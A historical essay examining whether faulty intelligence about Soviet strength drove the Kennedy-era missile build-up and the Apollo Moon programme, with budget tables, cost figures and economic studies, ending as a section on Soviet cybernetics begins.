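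Kennedy changed the budget on 28 March, while that forecast still stood. He asked for ten more Polaris submarines, bringing the total to 29. He also replaced the 90 Minutemen intended for trains with 150 in silos, cancelled 18 Titans and paid to double Minuteman production capacity. Together with changes to other forces, this added about $2 billion to the spending authority Eisenhower had requested. In July Kennedy asked for another $3.2 billion because of the crisis over Berlin, but most of that was for conventional forces.

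The table sets the main decisions beside the intelligence of the day. The last two rows give the true number of Soviet launchers.

| Date | American decision or statement | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Eisenhower's last budget: 540 Minutemen, 19 Polaris submarines | 140–200 forecast for mid-1961 |
| February 1961 | McNamara tells reporters that the Soviet Union is probably not ahead | same forecast |
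| March 1961 | Kennedy's changes: 600 Minutemen, 29 submarines | same forecast |
| September 1961 | McNamara's plan for 1,887 missiles by mid-1967 | 10–25 estimated |
| January 1962 | Budget: 800 Minutemen, 35 submarines | no marked rise expected in the near term |
| January 1963 | Budget: 950 Minutemen, 41 submarines | 38 the previous summer |
| January 1964 | Budget: 1,000 Minutemen, 41 submarines | 91 the previous summer |

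In his September memorandum, McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, perhaps because he had drafted it before the new estimate arrived. He described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program" and expected it to produce 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. The Air Force expected about 850. His plan would give the United States 849 by then, enough to match the Soviet Union even if the Air Force was right. If McNamara's more likely forecast was right, the United States would have two to four times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, as well as 288 Polaris missiles and 630 B-52s.

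Eisenhower had planned 844, or about half, of the 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris launchers in place in 1967. Kennedy added 220 in March 1961, when the official forecast still pointed to a missile gap. The other 592 came from budgets that he and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, sent to Congress after the intelligence agencies had abandoned that forecast. Most of the increase over Eisenhower's plan therefore cannot have come from a belief that the Soviet Union was already ahead.

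### Why the orders kept coming

Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) criticises the official justification for the build-up and examines the programmes Kennedy inherited, the politics of the missile gap and the bargaining within the defence establishment. Documents from 1961 support much of this approach, though some of these pressures affected the size of the force more than others.

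Kennedy's campaign promises best explain the first months of the build-up. He ordered faster missile work before he had the results of the review he had commissioned, and his staff denied McNamara's remark when it threatened to undermine the reason for that order. The promises explain less about the budgets of 1963 and 1964, because by then he could have claimed that he had closed the gap. They probably made it harder for him to go below Eisenhower's plan, since he would have been cutting a force he had called dangerously small.

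Existing contracts also limited his choices. Of the $8.9 billion that McNamara wanted for long-range nuclear forces in fiscal 1963, $6.9 billion, or 78 per cent, was the cost of decisions from earlier years. These commitments help explain why spending stayed high after the estimates fell, but they do not explain new orders. McNamara was also prepared to end programmes he considered poor value. He recommended against buying more B-52s, and in December 1961 he cancelled the plan to put Minutemen on trains. He had justified that plan partly as insurance against "being heavily outnumbered" by Soviet ICBMs, so better news about the Soviet force may have saved money in this case.

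The Air Force wanted far more missiles than McNamara did. In September 1961 it asked for 600 more Minutemen in silos in the next year's budget, while he recommended 100, and it wanted 2,300 by mid-1967. Together, the Air Force and Navy proposals would have given the United States 3,569 missiles by mid-1967 and cost almost $10 billion more over five years. According to WGBH, the general in charge of Strategic Air Command told Kennedy in 1962 what he would do "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". McNamara recalled that the Air Force's chief of staff had reduced this request to 3,000, and that he himself had recommended 1,000.

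Such large requests made 1,000 look moderate. It is harder to show that they made McNamara choose a higher number than he otherwise would have, because the Army and Navy both wanted to buy "at most" 100 more silo-based Minutemen that year. The evidence that he made a concession on bombers is clearer. After the service chiefs complained on 11 September that the United States would lose nuclear strength as it retired its old B-47s, McNamara added five B-47 wings to his plans for fiscal 1963 and 1964.

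McNamara told WGBH that members of Congress also constantly pressed him to buy more strategic weapons. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minutemen when White House advisers thought fewer would do. McNamara replied that this was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". The story is second-hand, but it fits the total approved in the January 1963 budget. It also fits Ball's emphasis on politics, since in it McNamara justified the number by what Congress would accept rather than by what the Soviet Union had.

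Still, McNamara could resist Congress. In 1961 it voted about $500 million for bombers he did not want, and he refused to spend it. Pressure over missiles outlasted the original gap. In 1967 Bernard Schriever, the retired general who had led ICBM development, signed a report to the House Armed Services Committee claiming that the Soviet Union had passed the United States in total explosive power. According to the editorial *Head 'Em Off at 'The Gap'*, the report warned that this new gap could become "massive" by 1971.

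### Survivable forces and the worst case

Some of the build-up made sense whatever the Soviet Union was doing. In early 1961 McNamara received a briefing on WSEG-50, a Pentagon study of strategic weapons completed before Kennedy took office. The State Department says the study concluded that the United States should be able to keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats far larger than the intelligence agencies were forecasting. According to a planning paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, policymakers also wanted weapons that could survive repeated attacks and remain under the president's control during a long war.

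Missiles in silos and submarines met those needs better than bombers on open airfields. McNamara pointed out that the United States could have three times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and still be unsafe if its missiles were unprotected and close together. The new missiles also partly replaced older weapons. McNamara planned to cut the bomber force from 1,720 aircraft in 1961 to 710 in 1967, mostly by retiring B-47s.

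The need for survivable weapons explains why the United States bought Minuteman and Polaris, but not why it bought so many. McNamara's staff calculated what the planned 1965 force could do after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack. Under their middle set of assumptions, the force would destroy 80 per cent of the industrial floor space in the Soviet Union's 170 largest cities. If almost everything went wrong, it would still destroy 69 per cent. The larger force the services wanted would destroy the same percentages in both cases. If the only aim had been to deter an attack by threatening Soviet cities, the United States could have stopped adding missiles sooner.

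McNamara also wanted to be able to strike Soviet military targets. His list for 1967 contained 1,350 to 2,200 aiming points, of which only 200 were in cities and industrial areas. Between 500 and 1,500 were missile sites that the Soviet Union might have by then. He included 400 to 1,100 hardened ICBM sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening any. Since an attacker needs at least one weapon for each site, a higher forecast of Soviet missiles meant a larger American force. A version of the missile gap therefore remained in his calculations as a forecast for the late 1960s, even after the agencies had corrected their count for 1961.

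McNamara later told WGBH that he based the force of 1,000 Minutemen on the "most probable worst case". He planned for a larger Soviet force than the most likely one, because Soviet leaders might choose to build more. He said he had to look five to seven years ahead, since new missiles took that long to design, build and deploy.

In 1961 he had been more reassuring, writing to Kennedy that American intelligence would find out in time if the Soviet Union exceeded even the most pessimistic estimates. He was raising Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 a month, and new missiles in silos would take about 26 months from order to deployment. Five to seven years may have been realistic for a new type of missile, but Minuteman was already going into production. The United States could therefore have ordered fewer at first and added more if the Soviet force grew. Insurance was a better argument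 for building the production capacity than for ordering all 1,000 missiles.

McNamara recalled that Carl Kaysen, who worked for Kennedy's National Security Council, thought about 400 Minutemen would be enough. McNamara believed Kaysen had planned for the most likely Soviet force and conceded that Kaysen "may well have been right". If the United States would have bought only 400 had it known Soviet plans, the other 600 were an overinvestment of about $3.3 billion over five years at McNamara's 1961 prices, roughly a tenth of what he planned to spend on long-range nuclear forces. This is only a rough illustration, because McNamara was unsure of Kaysen's number, and Kennedy might have bought more than 400 for domestic reasons even with perfect information.

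### McNamara's speech of September 1967

McNamara gave his best-known account of the build-up on 18 September 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco. He announced a $5 billion defence against a future Chinese missile attack, but *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported that he spent nearly three-quarters of the speech on the nuclear balance with the Soviet Union. He appealed for talks to limit missiles and bombers on both sides.

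He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more. The United States had no evidence that the Soviets planned to do so but could not be sure, so it insured itself with a large Minuteman and Polaris programme. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He said the resulting superiority was greater than he had originally planned and more than the country required. He did not say the decision had been wrong given what he knew at the time.

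In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that 400 of the more than 2,200 weapons on alert would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Part of the surplus was an allowance for weapons that a surprise attack might destroy or that might fail to reach their targets.

His statement is strong evidence of overinvestment because he had recommended the orders himself. But he made it six years later, while arguing for arms control and against a much larger missile defence. Presenting the build-up as a mistake caused by uncertainty helped his case. Blaming poor information also drew attention away from the demands of Congress and the Air Force.

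Better intelligence could not have removed all the uncertainty, because no source could report decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made. In September 1961 McNamara already knew roughly how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but he did not know how large its future force would be. He told Kennedy that this depended on Soviet decisions that "may not yet have been made" and that American decisions would influence.

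McNamara told WGBH that the force was also large because, to be certain of deterrence, he had deliberately assumed that Soviet leaders would tolerate far more destruction than he thought they would. As a result, he said, the United States "bought and maintained a much larger force than we needed for deterrence". A more accurate estimate of Soviet missiles would not have changed that assumption. His 1967 explanation therefore explains some of the excess, but it leaves out the part that came from his standard of deterrence and from politics.

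### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was ahead. Time's *Our Real Strength* quotes him as saying that after a surprise attack the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He was speaking to businessmen in Virginia, but Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Gilpatric's real audience was Khrushchev and other world leaders. Khrushchev could no longer expect boasts about missile production to hide his weakness.

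The following May, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 40 launchers, 24 for missiles with a range of about 1,300 miles and 16 for missiles that could fly about twice as far. The Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers that summer, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of missile launchers it could use to hit the United States. It already had medium- and intermediate-range missiles, so putting them in Cuba was a faster and cheaper way to narrow the gap than building more ICBMs.

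Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he put missiles in Cuba to protect it from an American invasion and to make the balance of power more equal. His fear of an invasion was reasonable, since the United States had sponsored a failed one by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. But Soviet troops and short-range weapons might have deterred an invasion, so the second motive better explains why he chose missiles that could reach Washington. He also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove as part of the settlement, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

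American superiority in 1962 owed little to the extra missiles Kennedy had ordered. McNamara expected the United States to have 222 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by the middle of that year, all from programmes Eisenhower had started. The first Minutemen became operational only during the crisis in October, and bombers still carried most American nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had kept Eisenhower's missile plan unchanged, Khrushchev would have faced almost the same imbalance in May 1962. Kennedy's orders could still have influenced him by showing that the imbalance would soon grow, and Gilpatric's speech made the imbalance harder to hide.

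### The later Soviet build-up

The Soviet ICBM force grew quickly in the second half of the 1960s. In his last report to Congress, McNamara said the Soviet Union had more than doubled its land-based ICBMs in a year to over 700, according to a 1968 broadcast later published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016). The Soviet total passed the American total of 1,054 around the end of the decade and was about 1,500 in the early 1970s.

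In September 1961 McNamara warned Kennedy that trying to acquire the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike would put Soviet leaders in a position they were likely to find intolerable, and would risk an arms race. He rejected that aim, but he still planned to strike Soviet missile sites and bomber bases in retaliation. Soviet leaders could not easily tell this plan from preparation for a first strike, since weapons able to destroy missile sites after an attack could also destroy them before one. Some Air Force leaders did want a first-strike force, and McNamara told WGBH that they said so in a memorandum he quoted to Kennedy in November 1962.

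McNamara estimated that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union about 300, with only a small number on missiles on either side. The Soviet missiles also had no protection against attack. He thought this gave Soviet leaders reason to fear an American first strike and, in a crisis, to fire before they lost their weapons. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviet Union was beginning to harden its missile sites, McNamara said "thank God". Building silos and adding missiles was a sensible response to American superiority, and an American planner in the same position would probably have recommended it.

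After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. People often quote this remark as proof that the humiliation in Cuba caused the later build-up, but the Soviet government had authorised the SS-9, its large new ICBM, in April 1962, six months before the crisis. It approved the smaller SS-11, which became the most numerous Soviet ICBM of the period, in March 1963. Cuba may have influenced how many missiles the Soviet Union bought, but it cannot have caused the decision to develop the SS-9. American superiority, which Gilpatric had announced six months before that decision, is a more likely cause.

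Even so, Soviet leaders would probably have wanted a large missile force without Kennedy's extra orders. Eisenhower's plan would have left them facing about 1,100 missiles and a much stronger bomber fleet, so they would still have had to build hundreds of ICBMs to catch up. Soviet missile designers and the armed forces also had their own reasons to seek new programmes, and Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was more willing to give the military what it wanted. Without fuller records of how Soviet leaders chose the number of missiles, historians cannot say how much smaller the Soviet force would have been if the United States had stopped at 1,100.

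The United States also reacted to the Soviet build-up less automatically than the idea of an arms race suggests. In November 1965, in the draft memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but planned to replace the older models, partly with a version that could carry several separately aimed warheads. Late in 1966 he reported that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened ICBMs faster than the agencies had forecast the year before. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he noted that this was still within the "higher than expected" case on which he had based American plans. He could therefore leave the number of launchers unchanged, so the 1961 build-up, which he had intended as insurance, had been of some use.

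In his San Francisco speech, McNamara described a "mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons, as Time's *The Missing Card* reported. He attributed it partly to what the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) calls the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side builds to offset what the other has built or might build. This explains the Soviet effort to catch up better than it explains what followed. The United States added no more ICBM launchers after 1967, but the Soviet Union went on to build several hundred more than the United States had. Harold Brown, who had worked for McNamara and became defence secretary in 1977, later complained that the Soviet Union built whether the United States was building or cutting. Soviet leaders had not seen a real halt, because the number of American warheads was still growing, but they were no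 longer simply matching the number of American launchers.

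## Gagarin's flight and the Apollo programme

On 12 April 1961, two weeks after President Kennedy sent Congress his first changes to the missile programme, the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. He circled the earth once and landed less than two hours after launch. His rocket was a version of the SS-6, which worked far better as a space launcher than as a weapon.

The United States could not yet match Gagarin's flight. Its first astronaut, Alan Shepard, flew for 15 minutes on 5 May and did not reach orbit. American officials had overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles, but they were right that the Soviet Union was ahead in heavy rockets.

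### Kennedy's question and the answers

In March Kennedy had approved more money for large rockets but put off a decision on Apollo, a three-person spacecraft that NASA wanted to build. Before Gagarin flew, many people thought a Moon landing too expensive, according to DPLA's *International Politics*. On 20 April, a day after the American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a landing. He also asked whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". His remaining questions, none of them about science or defence, concerned cost, working hours, types of rocket and whether the country was making its maximum effort.

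Two NASA officials answered goal by goal: Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket centre but wrote in a personal capacity, and Hugh Dryden, the agency's deputy head.

| Goal | Von Braun | Dryden |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | not a good chance | no chance |
| Instruments landed gently on the Moon | a sporting chance | Soviets could do it already |
| Crew around the Moon | a sporting chance, 1965–66 | a chance, by 1966 |
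| Crew on the Moon and back | an excellent chance, 1967–68 | a chance, 1967 |

In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, von Braun (1961) argued that the United States had its best chance of beating the Soviet Union at the hardest goal, landing people on the Moon and bringing them back. He started from the weight each side could lift. The Soviet Union had just shown that it could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, while the American one-man capsule weighed 3,900. With that rocket the Soviets could orbit several people at once, or send one person around the Moon if they accepted a risk that NASA would not. But the rocket could land only about 1,400 pounds gently on the Moon, too little to include a rocket for the return journey.

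Von Braun calculated that landing on the Moon and returning required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the existing Soviet one, able to put roughly 140,000 pounds into orbit. The Soviet Union could lift about 10 per cent of that weight and the United States about 3 per cent. Both would have to build a new rocket, so the existing Soviet one gave little advantage. If anything, von Braun underestimated the increase needed, since the Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon could lift about 20 times as much as the Soviet rocket of 1961.

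Dryden made a second argument, about time, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He thought the Soviets had probably begun working towards earth orbit in 1954, and that the United States had been trying to do in under three years what had taken them seven. He doubted the Soviets had a comparable head start on a Moon landing, and he expected American industry to make up whatever lead they had.

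In his reply, *Evaluation of Space Program*, Vice President Johnson (1961) conceded that the Soviets might have a head start even on a Moon landing, but thought the United States "could conceivably be first" by 1966 or 1967. He wrote that other countries would tend to side with whichever power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space.

Most of these advisers stood to gain from a large programme. NASA would receive the money, and von Braun had wanted to send people to the Moon for decades. Johnson also consulted three businessmen, one of whom, George Brown, owned a Houston construction firm that later won work on NASA's new centre there. But the advisers' central argument did not depend on a high estimate of Soviet strength. They accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead and looked for a contest in which its lead would matter least.

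On 8 May NASA head James Webb and McNamara jointly recommended a Moon landing. They argued that great feats in space could earn national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

### What Apollo cost

Dryden's notes give a rough estimate of what an earlier Moon landing would cost. The ten-year space plan that NASA drew up under Eisenhower would have cost $17.9 billion and led to a landing between 1970 and 1975. NASA had since raised that figure to $22.3 billion to pay for back-ups in case parts of the work failed. Aiming for 1967 would cost $33.7 billion over the same ten years, about $11 billion more. Dryden attributed most of the difference to paying for the programme over a shorter period, so NASA would have spent some of that $11 billion in the 1970s anyway.

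Kennedy warned Congress of "very heavy costs" (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reprints the yearly figures below from budget records that Casey Dreier collected for The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group. They show the contracts and other commitments NASA made in each fiscal year (July to June), in the dollars of the time.

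| Fiscal year | Apollo | Events in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $57 million | |
| 1961 | $299 million | Gagarin's flight, Kennedy's Moon speech |
| 1962 | $881 million | |
| 1963 | $2,001 million | |
| 1964 | $3,173 million | Kennedy's offer of a joint mission |
| 1965 | $3,197 million | Moscow approves a landing programme |
| 1966 | $3,334 million | |
| 1967 | $3,375 million | Fire kills three Apollo astronauts |
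| 1968 | $3,005 million | |
| 1969 | $2,454 million | Apollo 8, first failure of the Soviet Moon rocket |
| 1970 | $1,934 million | First Moon landing |
| 1971 | $1,112 million | |
| 1972 | $775 million | |
| 1973 | $180 million | Last Moon landing |
| Total | $25.8 billion | |

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Including the two-person Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes that prepared the way, the total was $28 billion in the dollars of the time. The figure of about $20 billion given in many accounts leaves out buildings, salaries and the tracking network, according to Dreier (2019) in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*.

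NASA's budget rose from 0.9 per cent of federal spending in 1961 to a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023). Between 1960 and 1965 the agency's staff grew from about 10,000 to 34,000, and its contractors' workforce from about 30,000 to 377,000. This expansion was much larger than the one after Sputnik, and it came soon after Gagarin's flight, which set it off. Kennedy had postponed the decision on Apollo in March 1961, but two months later he made Apollo the centre of the space programme.

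### The Soviet programme that did not yet exist

Soon after Kennedy's speech, CIA analysts looked for a Soviet equivalent of Apollo and found no evidence of one. According to *Dagger of the mind* (Vick and Day, 2016), they also listed the steps that Soviet engineers would have to take before a Moon landing, with a range of dates for each, so they knew what to watch for. In 1963 American satellites photographed the start of a huge construction project at the Soviet launch range in Kazakhstan.

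In a memorandum that April, the intelligence agencies put the chances at "better than even" that the Soviets would try to land on the Moon before the Americans or in close competition with them. They added that they could not be sure and that Soviet aims might be more modest. *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing*, a page in The Black Vault's online archive of declassified files, quotes the memorandum.

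No photograph of the launch site could have revealed its purpose in April 1963, because the Soviet government had not yet decided on one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J* reports that the Soviet Union began its new rocket as a general-purpose heavy launcher. Its leaders concluded only in late 1963 that the Americans were serious about the Moon, and they secretly approved a landing programme in 1964. The agencies were wrong about the state of Soviet plans but right about their direction, partly because the American programme helped push the Soviet Union towards a Moon landing.

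By the end of June 1964 NASA had committed $6.4 billion to Apollo, a quarter of its eventual cost. The United States had been racing the Soviet Union to the Moon for three years, but the Soviet Union had no approved plan to land there during that time.

### Kennedy's offer of a joint mission

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a joint expedition. He had raised the idea privately with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, days after committing the United States to a Moon landing, so the proposal was not simply a response to the cost. By 1963, however, the cost had become a problem for him. Congress was cutting NASA's budget request, and critics were asking whether the Soviets were racing at all.

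Kennedy's offer of a joint flight to the Moon fits with what he told Webb in a recorded meeting in November 1962, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense because it would put the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. The offer is harder to reconcile with the idea that he wanted an American on the Moon for its own sake, or that he thought the landing had great military value. If his aim was to beat a rival, an agreement with that rival could achieve much of it for less money. After the nuclear test ban treaty of summer 1963, a joint flight would also have been a useful sign of better relations.

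Khrushchev had not accepted the offer when Kennedy died that November. Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint moon landing with any other country without congressional consent.

### How the N1 failed

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, started late and never had enough money. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Soviet military opposed the lunar mission because of its cost, and that rival design bureaus fought for control of it. Soviet leaders also divided their effort between Sergei Korolev's bureau, which was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon with the N1, and Vladimir Chelomey's, which was to send a crew around the Moon on a smaller rocket, the Proton.

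In a 1964 estimate, also hosted by The Black Vault, American analysts put total Soviet space spending up to that June at $6 billion to $10 billion, substantially below the American total. The range was wide mainly because they did not know when a Soviet landing programme had begun or would begin. They also calculated that more than a third of Soviet space launches had failed, which Moscow had hidden from the public by announcing only successes.

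Von Braun had been right that a Moon landing would require both countries to design new rockets, and the United States succeeded with a better engine. It was already developing the F-1 in 1961, and five of these powered the first stage of the Saturn V. The first stage of the Soviet N1 needed thirty smaller engines, which Moon Hoax Debunked's *The real conspiracy* (2017) describes as very difficult to control together. Soviet engineers also had no test stand for firing the whole first stage, so they had to find its faults in flight.

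All four launches of the Soviet N1 moon rocket, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet leadership cancelled the project after the fourth failure, according to David's *Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed*.

### What American intelligence got right

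Estimates of the Soviet lunar programme were better than the missile estimates of the late 1950s. In the mid-1960s Sherman Kent, who still chaired the Board of National Estimates, wrote that he did not believe the Soviets were working to Apollo's schedule, although he could not rule it out. He put their earliest possible landing at about mid-1969. He added that they might speed up if they saw Apollo slipping, and someone wrote beside this comment, "They also might not." The online magazine The Space Review reproduces the exchange. According to The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain*, analysts had concluded by about 1967 that the N1 programme could not compete with Apollo.

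The analysts had advantages over those who had counted missiles, because satellites could return repeatedly to a single known site and a Moon rocket was too large to hide. Even so, their early forecasts predicted that the Soviet programme would move faster than it did, and when it slowed down they could not explain why, according to The Space Review. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* quotes the agencies as seeing "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties" in June 1969. They had missed the failure of the first N1 four months earlier.

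Webb received regular briefings on the new rocket and sometimes used it to argue for money. In October 1964 he said publicly that there was "increasing evidence" of it, but he could not describe the photographs, and sceptics came to call it "Webb's Giant". He spoke about it again in 1967, when his budget was in trouble. That March, after the fire that killed three astronauts, the agencies still thought the Soviets were unlikely to land on the Moon first, according to The Space Review's *Webb's Giant*.

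Despite the warnings, NASA's budget fell from fiscal 1967 onward, two years before the Moon landing. *Bubbles in Society* (2008) concludes that Cold War rhetoric had lost its power as the Vietnam War widened the deficit. Apollo also needed less money by then because NASA had finished much of the expensive development work.

### Apollo 8

Soviet plans had their clearest effect on Apollo's schedule in 1968. NASA had intended to test the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, in Earth orbit that December, but the module was late. In August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending a crew to the Moon without it. NASA's leaders knew from intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was preparing to send cosmonauts around the Moon and might try before the end of the year. Von Braun had warned in 1961 about such a flight, which did not need a giant rocket.

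In September 1968, the Soviet spacecraft Zond 5 flew around the Moon carrying tortoises and returned to Earth. NASA announced in November that it would send Apollo 8 to the Moon, and the spacecraft entered lunar orbit with three astronauts on Christmas Eve.

The late lunar module was reason enough to change the plan, and Low proposed the change a month before Zond 5 flew. But the delay alone does not explain why NASA accepted such a bold alternative. The Saturn V had flown only twice, both times without a crew, and several of its engines had failed or shut down early on the second flight. The prospect of a Soviet crew flying to the Moon first probably made senior officials more willing to take the risk. In this case, the perception of a small gap was fairly accurate. The Soviets had a spacecraft that could make the trip, but it was not yet safe enough for cosmonauts, and the next Zond crashed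 on its return in November.

### What Apollo did for the economy

Advocates of large research programmes often cite Apollo as proof that such spending pays for itself through new technology. The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tested that claim for manufacturing and found "only modest economic effects".

The difficulty is that NASA did not hand out contracts at random. It looked for firms that were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown quickly without it. The two economists got around this with intelligence files:

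1. They collected declassified American estimates of the Soviet space programme and picked out the technical terms.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for similar language, which showed where firms had been working on the building blocks of spaceflight before NASA existed.
3. They rated an industry in a given county as highly space-capable if its patents scored above the median.
4. They compared the growth of aerospace and electronics in those places, before and after 1958, with the growth of other industries and of less capable places.

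Soviet files were appropriate for the purpose because Soviet engineers had to solve the same physical problems but did not choose their technologies to suit American firms. A list based on NASA's choices would have favoured fields in which American companies were already strong. The data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before 1958 the space-capable industries grew no faster than the others, which supports the comparison.

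Afterwards the space industries grew much faster. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the gain at 35 to 50 per cent in employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys). Other industries in the same counties did not share in the gain, nor did neighbouring counties. Firms in the space industries became larger but not measurably more productive. Whalley noted that the effects were not much greater in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although useful new technology often takes decades to spread.

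The paper estimates that each extra $1 billion in contracts added about $300 million to output, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. The multiplier for government spending is usually 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. A low multiplier is plausible for the 1960s because unemployment was low for much of the decade and many of the engineers who joined Apollo would otherwise have been doing other design work.

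The method has limits, some of which Kantor and Whalley acknowledge in their 2023 draft. They did not measure effects outside manufacturing or abroad, or the results of work at universities and NASA's own centres. Leaving out universities may matter little, because they accounted for under 2 per cent of the people working on NASA projects in 1965. A larger problem is that comparing places cannot reveal a benefit that all of them received equally. For example, Apollo's guidance computer made NASA an important early customer for integrated circuits. If that helped to make chips cheaper for every manufacturer in the country, a comparison between counties would not show the gain.

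Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo reach a more favourable conclusion in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*. They traced citations between patents and used an economic model to estimate how space technology influenced other fields. They found a positive effect on innovation and growth, strongest in the 1960s and 1970s. Tracing citations can show ideas spreading across the whole country, which comparing counties cannot. But a patent that cites a space patent might have appeared without it. The study also covers the whole aerospace sector, so it is less informative about Apollo than Kantor and Whalley's.

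### The case for prestige

Whalley argues that people should judge Apollo by how much they value sending someone to the Moon and back. Kennedy judged it in much the same way. Neither he nor Johnson justified the landing mainly as an economic programme, so a low multiplier does not mean that Apollo failed.

The value of the prestige is harder to measure. Kantor describes the geopolitical benefits as real, but his study does not measure them. Johnson's prediction that countries would line up behind the leader in space is difficult to confirm, since governments chose their allies for many reasons and few, if any, can easily be shown to have changed sides because of Apollo. The landing did end the run of Soviet firsts that had embarrassed Washington since 1957. *Looking Back at Apollo* (Cowing, 2011) quotes *The Economist*, which saw "no accountant's answer" to whether the project was worthwhile.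 The magazine argued that people had forgotten how urgent it once seemed to show that the free world could outperform its rival, and that the landing had also changed how people everywhere saw themselves and their planet.

Apollo cost each American about $125 in all, or roughly $10 a year. In polls for most of the 1960s, a majority did not think it was worth the money, with the main exception around the time of the landing. Eisenhower, who had argued with his own officials over the value of prestige after Sputnik, continued to criticise the Moon race in retirement. Public doubt weakens any claim that Kennedy was simply giving voters what they wanted, but it does not settle the matter, because Johnson was mainly concerned with opinion in other countries.

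False intelligence explains little of the decision to go to the Moon. Gagarin's flight and the Soviet lead in rockets were real, and they would have hurt American prestige even if Kennedy had known that Moscow had no plan for a Moon landing. Better information might have changed the deadline. The last N1 launch failed in November 1972, so an American landing on Eisenhower's timetable, between 1970 and 1975, would probably still have been the first. Nobody could have known that in 1961, and a slower American programme might have led the Soviet Union to make different choices. Any overinvestment was in the extra cost of hurrying, for which Dryden's $11 billion is an upper estimate.

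## Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the early 1960s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon run its whole economy by computer. Their warnings led to a panel of experts but very little funding. Twenty years later, Japan announced a plan to build computers that could reason, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a programme that its sponsors promoted partly as a response. Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan came close to achieving what the alarmed Americans expected, so the actual size of the threat cannot explain why the response to Japan was so much larger.

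### What Soviet scientists hoped for

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. Wiener and his colleagues thought the same mathematics could describe a brain, an automatic gun or a society.

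Soviet writers attacked cybernetics as a "pseudo-science" in the early 1950s, but it became fashionable after Stalin's death, as the historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). In October 1961 the Soviet Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party's new programme promised to use computers widely in industry and planning. The boldest proposal was to collect economic data at regional computer centres and join the centres through a national network into one automated system for managing the economy.

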